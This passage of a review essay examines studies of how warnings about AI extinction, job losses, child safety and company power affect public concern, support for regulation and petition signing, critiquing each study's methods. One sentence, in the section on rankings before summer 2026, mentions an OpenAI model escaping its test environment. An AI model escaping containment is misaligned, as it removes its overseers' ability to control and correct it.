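| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
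| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |

All five groups began at almost the same level, and the people who read the warnings ended up agreeing most with the alarming statements. Hou and colleagues did not test these differences between groups. The gap with the recommendation-system groups is more than half a point, which is probably too large to be chance, but the gap with the language-model groups is much smaller and less certain. The exclusions may also have made the groups less alike, since they removed 3 of the 100 people who read the warnings but 38 of the 200 who read the plain text about language models. There is therefore some reason to think the warnings increased belief in loss of control, although the official result is inconclusive.

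The language-model texts, which did not predict catastrophe, may have had an effect of their own. They explained that nobody fully understands how the models work, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. A neutral explanation of how AI works could therefore make some claims about control more believable.

The study mainly tested anthropomorphic language, which attributes human characteristics to AI. Depending on the version of the text, readers were told that nobody understood how models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". When Hou and colleagues combined the data on the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect of this wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. The substance of a warning probably matters more than whether it describes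 AI as thinking or deciding, at least right after one reading.

People who read the warnings also used more anthropomorphic language themselves when they described a chatbot conversation. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds.

### Support for regulation and a pause

Hou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, as a reason to expect warnings to change opinion. In that experiment, conducted in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans from an opt-in panel read a one-sentence definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. The article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale but raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The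 article on benefits raised support for development by 0.24 points and did not reduce support for regulation.

The experiment is weak evidence about extinction messages, because the article on risks dealt largely with nearer-term harms such as serious errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in the sample, and the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

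*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, published in 2021, compared a sentence presenting AI as social progress with one presenting it as a Pandora's box that could wipe out the human race. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the first, 55% among those who read the second, and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing movie robots made no difference. A single sentence may be too little to change many people's minds, and in 2021 few people had used anything like ChatGPT.

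A master's dissertation by Johanna at the University of Oxford tested more directly how catastrophe messages affect policy support. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk) describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three articles about how AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One article covered only the risks, another emphasized promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

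All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a hopeful article raises support for regulation more than a fearful one. The fearful article raised support the most for a six-month pause on some AI development. It also raised the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's.

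Johanna also looked for the reasons behind these effects. Participants who felt more fear perceived a higher risk, but readers found the fearful article less credible. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which may explain why the hopeful article did well. These explanations are less certain than the effects. Johanna randomly assigned the articles, but not participants' emotions or faith in regulation, and someone who already favored a new agency would probably also expect it to work. Each tone had only one article, so some other feature of the writing could explain the differences. Johanna acknowledges testing too many things without robust hypotheses.

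In this experiment, even the article with no hopeful material increased support for regulation. Both it and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intention to read more about the risks and discuss them, but the experiment did not check whether anyone did so. The hopeful article still has a practical advantage for campaigners because it gives readers something to support. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone and that nothing can be done has little reason to sign a petition.

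Writing about a particular person may also help. In a study led by Tabi Ward and described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk. Stories about an individual victim raised concern more than versions that gave statistics about the same problem. Extinction has no past victims to write about, but the most compelling story in the study was fictional. It was set in the future and described a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. The other stories came from news reports about subjects such as deepfakes and harmful chatbots.

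A message can increase support for a policy, but by less than another message would. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that extinction was the least mobilizing of the harms tested in a British trial in March 2026.

### Audiences who say they have changed their minds

After the Harvard talk in March 2026, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by about 6 points in the 89 matched pairs of answers that Kestin and Soares collected. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median rose 20 points when the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

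People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who said they had previously heard "a little" about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard "a great deal", the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. After Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin led a 35-minute conversation that included objections, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Two people are too few to test that explanation, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a decline among experts weak.

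The pattern is stronger among newcomers, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk may have decided they had known little about the subject before. That would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

The audience was also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk 93% agreed, which left little room for an increase. Afterwards 96% agreed, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In a national poll of American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement. Still, the event was more like ordinary persuasion than an online experiment is, because people listened for about an hour, heard objections and could ask questions.

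Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, found larger changes in an online pilot that used a weaker method. He had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, then asked how the reading had affected them. After about three minutes on the material, 79% said they had become more concerned, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

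Those percentages do not measure how much the reading changed people's concern, because Wilson did not measure concern beforehand and gave every participant a text. Participants had to recall their earlier opinion and judge how far it had moved. Many could probably guess which answer Wilson hoped for, especially the 20 who were his friends and relatives. Someone who was already worried might also have chosen "more concerned" to show agreement with the text.

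Wilson's effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) measures how much the average answers to the four texts differed from one another. It does not show that the texts had a moderate effect on concern, as Wilson concludes, because it would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.18), so the text with the highest score, a story about gradual loss of control, may have come first by chance.

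*Paper Summary* describes an earlier study that measured the opinions of the American and Dutch public before and after an existential-risk message, so it didn't rely on people's memory of their earlier opinions. But it had no control group either, because all the participants received the same intervention.

Campaigners now spend money on online videos and usually count how many views they get. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. Paying popular creators clearly helps ControlAI reach more people, but view counts don't measure whether those people changed their minds. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to watch either a sponsored video or an unrelated one and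 then comparing their opinions.

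## Which theme people pick when messages compete

A campaign group that can pay for only one video needs to know how a message about extinction compares with one about, say, jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues compared six themes in their preference test of October 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

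The 1,063 respondents, all in the United States, chose between 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages to a similar length so that no theme could win because its messages were longer. But some messages stated a risk directly, while others told a story or appealed to what most people think. One story, about mental health, read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

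### How MaxDiff produces a score

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw a given message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18), and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

As Raynor and Castañeda of the market-research firm Logica Research point out, making people choose keeps them from calling every message very important.

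The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. The result lies between −1 and +1. The counts in this example are invented:

| Message | Appearances | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,500 | 1,400 | 500 | (1,400 − 500) / 3,500 = +0.26 |
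| B | 3,500 | 875 | 875 | 0 |
| C | 3,500 | 600 | 1,200 | (600 − 1,200) / 3,500 = −0.17 |

A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and as worst equally often. The message may have divided people (for example, 1,500 picks of each kind), or hardly anyone may have picked it (100 of each).

The scores only compare the messages with each other. Every question adds one best pick and one worst pick, so the 18 scores average roughly zero, however good or bad the messages are. A message could therefore change many people's opinions and still score zero or below, or change no one's and score above zero.

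### Three messages per theme

Each message appeared so many times that chance is unlikely to explain large differences between these 18 messages. The small number of messages per theme is a bigger problem, because three messages are a tiny sample of what someone could write about jobs or extinction.

The line about the therapist scored so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental-health theme. The other two messages averaged zero, so the theme's average was a third of the therapist line's score. If that line had scored −0.30, for example, the theme would have averaged −0.10. The theme's low average is therefore mostly evidence about one sentence, and is weak evidence that mental health is a poor subject for a campaign.

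One badly worded message could have lowered the average score for existential risk. Three messages that score −0.05, −0.05 and −0.35 have the same average as three that each score −0.15, but only the second result would suggest a problem with the theme. Trippenbach and colleagues mention no unusually low score among their existential-risk messages. They also report that messages about jobs and children beat those on other themes regardless of the approach they took. Both points suggest that the subject mattered more than the wording.

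Still, a single team wrote all the messages, and its members believe campaigners should talk about topics other than extinction. A fairer test would include a dozen messages about extinction, some of them written by people who think the topic can win support. It would also treat loss of control as a separate theme, because someone who dismisses a warning about human extinction might respond differently to one about machines that nobody can switch off.

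### Picking a message and acting on it

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that jobs and children have "the highest potential to mobilize people". But the test had no control group and did not record whether a message changed anyone's beliefs or led anyone to act. They call for controlled studies that would measure attitudes and behavior.

The paper describes the task in two ways. In one passage, respondents chose the messages most likely to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In another, they chose the messages they found most and least compelling. These are different measures, since a person can find a message compelling without intending to act on it.

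Under either description, respondents were predicting their own reactions, and they could be wrong. Ganga Shreedhar of the London School of Economics (LSE) led a randomized trial of climate messages with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, which according to LSE reached more than 350,000 Facebook users. People asked what kind of message would motivate them favored gentle and polite ones, but urgent instructions and pictures of floods close to home did better on Facebook, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. The trial shows that people's stated preferences can mislead campaigners, but it compared tones and images, so it doesn't show that the ranking of AI themes is wrong.

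People also describe the ranking differently when they repeat it. In April 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported Seismic as saying its research found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among potential concerns. The message test doesn't show this, because respondents compared messages rather than concerns. Someone very worried about extinction might still pick a message about jobs as the better reason to sign a petition.

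Even a message that mobilizes people may lead them to campaign for something other than preventing loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues want public anger about nearby harms to produce general rules, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that such campaigns could produce only narrow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. A petition for parental controls with a million signatures would be a success for child safety but might do nothing about systems that evade human control.

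Campaigners also don't have to choose a single theme. Raynor and Castañeda note that real communications usually combine a main claim with supporting points. A leaflet could open with jobs, then explain why companies may lose control of their systems. MaxDiff scores for separate messages can't show whether the second part would strengthen or weaken the first.

### A British trial with a real petition

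Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, proposed an experiment to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, says different groups would read about different harms. The researchers would then measure what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

The resulting trial, in March 2026, had 3,467 British participants. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports these scores on its index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score of 100 suggests the researchers scaled the index to the leading harm. If so, the 14 is relative to the environmental score, and doesn't mean that the extinction text moved 14% of its readers or that it put anyone off.

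More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This overall figure doesn't show which text led to the most signatures, or how many people would have signed without reading one.

The trial makes the Seismic result for extinction more credible, because a different team in a different country used random assignment and also found that extinction came last. It offers less support for putting jobs first. Jobs came well behind environmental harms, a theme that Trippenbach and colleagues did not test, and which theme comes first depends heavily on which themes are included.

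*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern in public behavior. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak evidence about the two subjects, because marching through London takes far more effort than signing a petition, and the people in Pennsylvania had a specific local project to stop.

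### Explanations borrowed from psychology

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. All three come from research on other subjects:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world. They may then dismiss or ignore the message that reminded them.
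- **Poor intuition for exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler promises one grain for the first square, two for the second, four for the third and so on, and the last square alone requires more than nine quintillion grains. A scenario in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, may therefore feel unrealistic.
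- **Lack of personal reference.** People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people know someone who has lost a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The message test did not measure any of these. Respondents didn't report their anxiety, estimate a growth rate or say how closely a message related to their lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the first or third applies to AI.

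Some of their own results fit the explanations badly. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have failed, but they did moderately well. In focus groups, participants kept bringing up two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots, so a death can also make a danger memorable. The theory might apply only to people's own deaths, but the talk that Kestin and Soares studied was about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and the audience's average estimate of the risk still rose. People who choose to attend such a talk may, however, be unusually willing to think about death.

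Poor intuition for exponential growth may explain why people find some scenarios far-fetched, but a reader can reject a one-line message about extinction without estimating growth. Lack of personal reference fits the success of the jobs and children themes better than it fits the rest of the ranking. Inequality and mental health are part of ordinary life, yet both did worse than weapons of mass destruction, which few Americans have experienced.

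Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though no such war had happened. They reply that many people at the time remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be true, but if a related experience can count as a reference point, it is hard to say in advance which dangers lack one.

A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction from AI is unlikely. They don't need a psychological defense against a claim they don't believe. A pollster could check this by comparing the choices of people who think extinction is likely with the choices of people who don't. If those who think it's likely also ranked extinction last, disbelief couldn't be the main reason.

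### Rating sixteen concerns

Another American study from October 2025 asked people about their concerns instead of their preferred messages. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes how the website Clearer Thinking had 403 people rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and jobs fourth.

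The two concerns closest to loss of control were the gradual handover of decisions to AI, which ranked seventh, and superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilization), which ranked 13th. Many of the averages were too close together for the exact order to be reliable. All the concerns except the suffering of AI systems averaged more than 2 ("somewhat concerned"), so a low rank did not mean people were indifferent. A MaxDiff test would not have shown this, because it only measures how items compare with each other.

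Ratings are also imperfect, because each one partly reflects how worried a person is about AI in general. People who rated one concern highly tended to rate the others highly too, with an average correlation of 0.48.

The study also casts some doubt on the idea that people need a personal stake. More respondents expressed high concern about AI's effects on society (55%) than about its effects on their own lives (35%). Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society. However, people may still need a personal reason to act on their concern, for example by signing a petition.

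In a small experiment, Clearer Thinking gave about half the participants a one-sentence definition of each concern and gave the rest a longer description with examples as well. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer text, which was not a statistically significant difference. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference, but groups of about 200 people are too small to rule out a modest effect.

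The three studies offered people different lists, which limits how far their rankings can agree:

| Study | What people did | Top of the list | Jobs | Extinction or superintelligence | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, U.S., October 2025 | Picked the best and worst messages | Jobs | 1st of 6 themes | Last of 6 themes | Environment, misinformation, scams |
| Travis M., U.S., October 2025 | Rated concerns | Misinformation | 4th of 16 | 13th of 16 | Environment, children's access to inappropriate content |
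| Social Change Lab, UK, March 2026 | Read about a harm, then reported or took action | Environmental harms | 58 out of 100 | 14 out of 100 (last) | Children's use of AI companions |

### Rankings from before the summer of 2026

All three studies predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, including the escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment. News can change a ranking like this. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction in their test, which ran days before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack.

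The incidents also make it possible to test the proposed explanations for why extinction messages did badly. If the reason was that nothing like an AI takeover had ever happened, these messages should do better now that people can point to a system that escaped. A real incident should help much less if people were avoiding thoughts of death. Testing the same 18 messages again would show whether the score for existential risk has changed, although a rise could also mean that more people now believe the warning.

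## Job-loss messages: wide concern, stubborn beliefs

Many more Americans expect AI to harm employment than worry about their own jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two national surveys of a random-sample panel. Between June 16 and July 19, 2026, 58% of adults expected AI to affect employment negatively over the next ten years, and 12% expected a positive effect. In the earlier survey, between February 17 and March 20, 29% were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

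The surveys took place months apart, but 1,241 people answered both, so a change in who took part can't explain much of the gap. The gap exists partly because 30% of the people in the earlier survey weren't working. Of those who were, about 41% were worried (29 / 70). The rest of the gap is consistent with sound judgment. If AI eliminates one job in ten, everyone who expected harm to employment will have been right, and so will most of the people who expected to keep their own job.

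The gap predates ChatGPT. In a paper that first appeared in July 2022, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. The gap narrows when the personal question includes friends and family. In a poll of working-class American voters for the advocacy group Working Families Power, 73% worried about job losses across the country and 62% about AI affecting them or people close to them, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*.

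Jobs came first in the Seismic message test, and about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a high priority. But in experiments, warnings about job losses have done little to make people fear for their own jobs, and their effects on policy views are uneven.

### Giving the threat a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer threat worries people more, using a sample of 2,440 U.S. adults, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and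 gave their views on several policies.

Taken together, the three forecasts increased concern about technological unemployment, but a nearer date did not generally increase it more than a distant one. None of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the group that read about 2060 was significantly more worried about losing their jobs than the control group. It also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result or with the paper's abstract. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable. That is possible, but a significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 do not show that the two dates had different effects. If the groups were equal in size, each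 had about 610 people, and the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two of them would be about ±0.11 standard deviations around the estimate, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

The idea behind the dates comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think about something more abstractly when it feels psychologically distant. It can feel distant because it is far off in time or space, happens to other people, or seems unlikely. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a worker who expects to be replaced in 2060 will think vaguely about "the future of work", while one who expects it in two years will think about the mortgage. The second worker should be more worried and more eager for the government to help.

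The first step of that argument now looks doubtful. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated a well-known experiment on distance in time as part of a project with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. The effect on how abstractly people think was 0.92 standard deviations in the original study but 0.08 in the repeat, which had 2,941 participants. Most participants in the project were young (average age under 22), and it did not measure worry or policy views. But if moving an event closer barely changes how abstractly people think about it, a date in a message about AI probably won't have much effect by changing how abstractly they think.

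A date could still matter for other reasons, such as credibility. In March 2024, a reader could dismiss the 2026 forecast as hype. A campaigner who repeated the experiment today could point to what AI has already done, but that would test a different message.

### Letting people see AI do the work

Reading a forecast may be less convincing than watching a machine do one's work. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complex passage. The researchers encouraged about half of the participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

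Those who used ChatGPT were no more likely to expect to lose their job to technology, or to a person with better technological skills. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to people like them and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses.

Yet they were more supportive of government help for workers. The increase was clearest for training, while the increases for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs were only borderline significant. Haslberger and colleagues attribute the added support to concern for society instead of oneself, which political scientists call sociotropic concern. They suggest that people who had just found ChatGPT useful expected to do well but thought others might not.

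That explanation came after the results. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered the opposite predictions about job fears and attitudes to AI. A simpler explanation for the result on training is that people who had just spent half an hour seeing what the tool could do may have thought that everyone should learn to use it. The increase in support for training came entirely from men, who were overrepresented in the sample.

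This study tested experience rather than a job-loss message, since nobody told participants that AI would take their jobs. They all already had ChatGPT accounts, and the tool was much weaker than it is today. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* acknowledges that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and companies use it more. The researchers plan to study whether self-interest then matters more.

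There is some evidence that it might. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues find that workers who use AI for more hours a week are more afraid of losing their jobs. The fear is concentrated among people who use it for the core of their work, such as programming, rather than for drafting text. This is a correlation, and programmers may have other reasons to worry. But it doesn't contradict the British experiment, because getting help with an email is very different from watching a program do the work you are paid for.

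### A politician's speech about lost jobs

In the largest experiment on job messages, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied why AI has not divided voters as trade and immigration have. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. Even in the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

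Everyone outside the control group read one of three short speeches by an invented politician:

- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI.
- The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

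Across the three countries, the pessimistic speech raised support for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. When people wrote down their reasons for or against intervention, those who had read the pessimistic speech were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses. Some of that increase probably came from remembering the speech, because readers had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

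People evidently wanted more government action after the speeches, even though the speeches did not significantly change how likely they thought they were to lose their own job to technology.

Participants could also choose any number of nine policies. The table shows each speech's effect on the American participants, in percentage points relative to the control group. The margins of error are about 3 to 4 points.

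| What people wanted | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some intervention by politicians | −5.7 | +2.8 | +6.3 |
| A tax on firms that use robots | −1.1 | +0.9 | +3.4 |
| Regulating AI and social media, or breaking up big tech companies | +2.5 | +5.6 | +3.0 |
| Redistribution (such as a basic income or unemployment benefits) | +1.3 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Education and workplace training | +5.9 | +6.8 | +5.3 |

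The pessimistic and optimistic speeches raised support for more training by about the same amount, which suggests that warnings about lost jobs weren't the cause. Thinking about AI for a few minutes may have been enough. Dropouts may also have contributed, because some people quit at the questions about the speech, which the control group didn't have to answer. Those who remained may have been more patient and ticked more boxes. Battiston and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, education, income and similar characteristics, and their results held up, but they couldn't adjust for patience.

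The results on the robot tax are better evidence that the job warning itself had an effect. In the three countries combined, people who read the pessimistic speech were significantly more likely to support the tax than those who read the optimistic one.

### Petitions and polarization

After choosing policies, participants could say whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three speeches. About 43% said they would, and about 3% signed.

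The phrase "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential" in the title of Battiston and colleagues' paper describes the effect of the optimistic and balanced speeches, which lowered willingness to sign any petition by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The pessimistic speech, which warned about jobs, had no significant effect, with an estimated rise of 0.8 points (95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to 3.3).

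People over 65 were an exception, which is striking because most people that age have no job to lose. The pessimistic speech made them 7.7 points more likely to choose the pessimistic petition (confidence interval about 4 to 11 points). Battiston and colleagues looked at many subgroups, so some differences will be due to chance, but this one is large.

Another pair of experiments suggests that warnings about job loss can discourage political activity. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) compared people who read that AI replaces jobs with people who read that it creates them, using samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States.

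People who read about replacement reported more erosion of trust in democracy, and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments, than people who read the hopeful message. With only these two messages compared, the difference in willingness could come from the hopeful one raising it, the gloomy one lowering it, or both. Political engagement is also a broader outcome than signing a petition. Someone who feels they have no say in decisions about AI might still click on a petition in a survey.

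On their question about polarization, Battiston and colleagues also argue that parties look for issues that divide voters, and that AI's effect on jobs doesn't divide them. The pessimistic speech mainly made optimists more concerned about jobs, and the optimistic speech mainly reassured pessimists, so opinions moved closer together. Of the 320 people who signed a petition on the website, 52% chose the balanced one.

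However, the invented politician had no party, and voters often take their views on a new issue from the party they support. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if one party campaigned against AI and the other defended it. Americans were already somewhat divided by party in the summer of 2026. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to harm employment, and 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it.

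### Restricting AI or helping workers

Job-loss messages seem to increase support for restricting technology more often than they increase support for welfare or retraining. Haslberger and colleagues describe a Spanish experiment, led by Aina Gallego, in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. In another experiment, which Battiston and colleagues cite, workers watched videos of language models doing the task those workers did most often. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

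This pattern has exceptions. Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not increase support for limiting automation, and using ChatGPT reduced support for limiting AI. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes three earlier studies in which Zhang also found that greater awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers.

Fear for one's own job doesn't seem to be the main source of support for regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, people aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their jobs (44%) but the least likely to say the government had done too little to regulate AI (57%). Among people over 65, only 8% were worried about their jobs, but 73% said the government had done too little. The age groups differ in many other ways, and by summer the gap on regulation had narrowed (64% versus 70%). Still, a campaign for AI laws doesn't need to convince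 people that they will lose their own jobs.

### Whose job is it to retrain?

In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, many people thought it was up to them to retrain. This could explain why job warnings don't make people demand government help, since someone who regards a threatened career as a personal problem will look for training rather than petition the government.

If that is right, people who learn that their jobs are at risk should become more interested in retraining, but the evidence conflicts. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes one experiment, led by Philipp Lergetporer, in which workers underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs and changed their training plans when they learned more. In another, by Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh, information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain.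 The second result is nearly the opposite of what the focus groups suggest.

The explanation also fits poorly with Battiston and colleagues' finding that 64% of their control group wanted politicians to intervene. But they asked about political action directly, whereas the focus-group participants rarely raised it themselves. Both findings could be accurate if people think first of what they can do about their own job but agree, when asked, that the government should act. People may also hold themselves responsible for their own careers and the government responsible for everyone else's.

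An experiment that Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered for June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, could help to settle this. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos, about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economic topic. They planned to measure expectations about people's own prospects, support for redistribution and support for AI regulation separately. They also planned to record whether participants sign up to improve their skills, so that they wouldn't rely only on what people say they would do. A similar study in Japan, *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, was due to start on August 29, 2026. It will test whether beliefs about AI's effect on jobs change how much redistribution people want. Neither registration includes results.

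## Messages about child safety and company power

A warning about lost jobs doesn't have to blame anyone. Messages about child safety draw attention to the children harmed, and those about company power blame the companies. Both usually lead to demands for rules on companies, such as age checks, liability for harm or limits on political spending. People who worry about loss of control also want to regulate companies, but they care most about how the AI behaves, for example whether people can shut it down. Even if a company checked every user's age and compensated every family its chatbot harmed, it could still build a system that it can't switch off.

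### Children and AI companions

Slightly more Americans expect AI to make children less safe online than expect it to harm employment. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June 16 to July 19, 2026, 61% expected a negative effect on children's online safety over the next ten years, including 40% who expected a very negative one. Only 11% expected a positive effect. Of the six areas in the survey, only personal privacy drew more negative answers (69%). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm to children's safety (66% to 57%), but this 9-point gap was smaller than the 16-point gap on employment.

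The question could cover chatbots, deepfakes or strangers who use AI to deceive children, so we can't tell which danger people had in mind. Polls about AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, are more specific. In their five-country survey of June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that 52% of parents worried about their children forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship. In January 2026, 63% of registered U.S. voters surveyed by the Institute for Family Studies opposed children having AI friends, including 23% who would allow exceptions.

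Technology's effect on children, like the risk of extinction, ranks below other concerns. When the institute asked American parents what worried them about their children's future, 39% named the way technology is changing childhood. More named health (51%), crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%).

Parents also disagree about whose job it is to protect children. *Proceed with Caution*, from the U.S. think tank Third Way, reports that 83% of voters supported safety standards for chatbots used by children, and only 7% trusted technology companies to set their own child-safety policies. Yet 60% of fathers thought parents should be mainly responsible for child safety. Mothers split more evenly, with 44% choosing parents and 48% the government. Many fathers must have supported the standards while still seeing child safety as mainly the parents' job.

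### Teenage suicides and searches for "AI regulation"

The two teenagers focus-group participants kept mentioning were Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Their deaths became widely known in October 2024 and August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute the strong reaction to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. A parent who can name a child who died may overestimate how often such deaths happen.

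Trippenbach and colleagues also point to Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when AI researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk. But searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as searches for "AI suicide" surged. They conclude that the suicide stories interested the public in regulation in a way that warnings of extinction had not.

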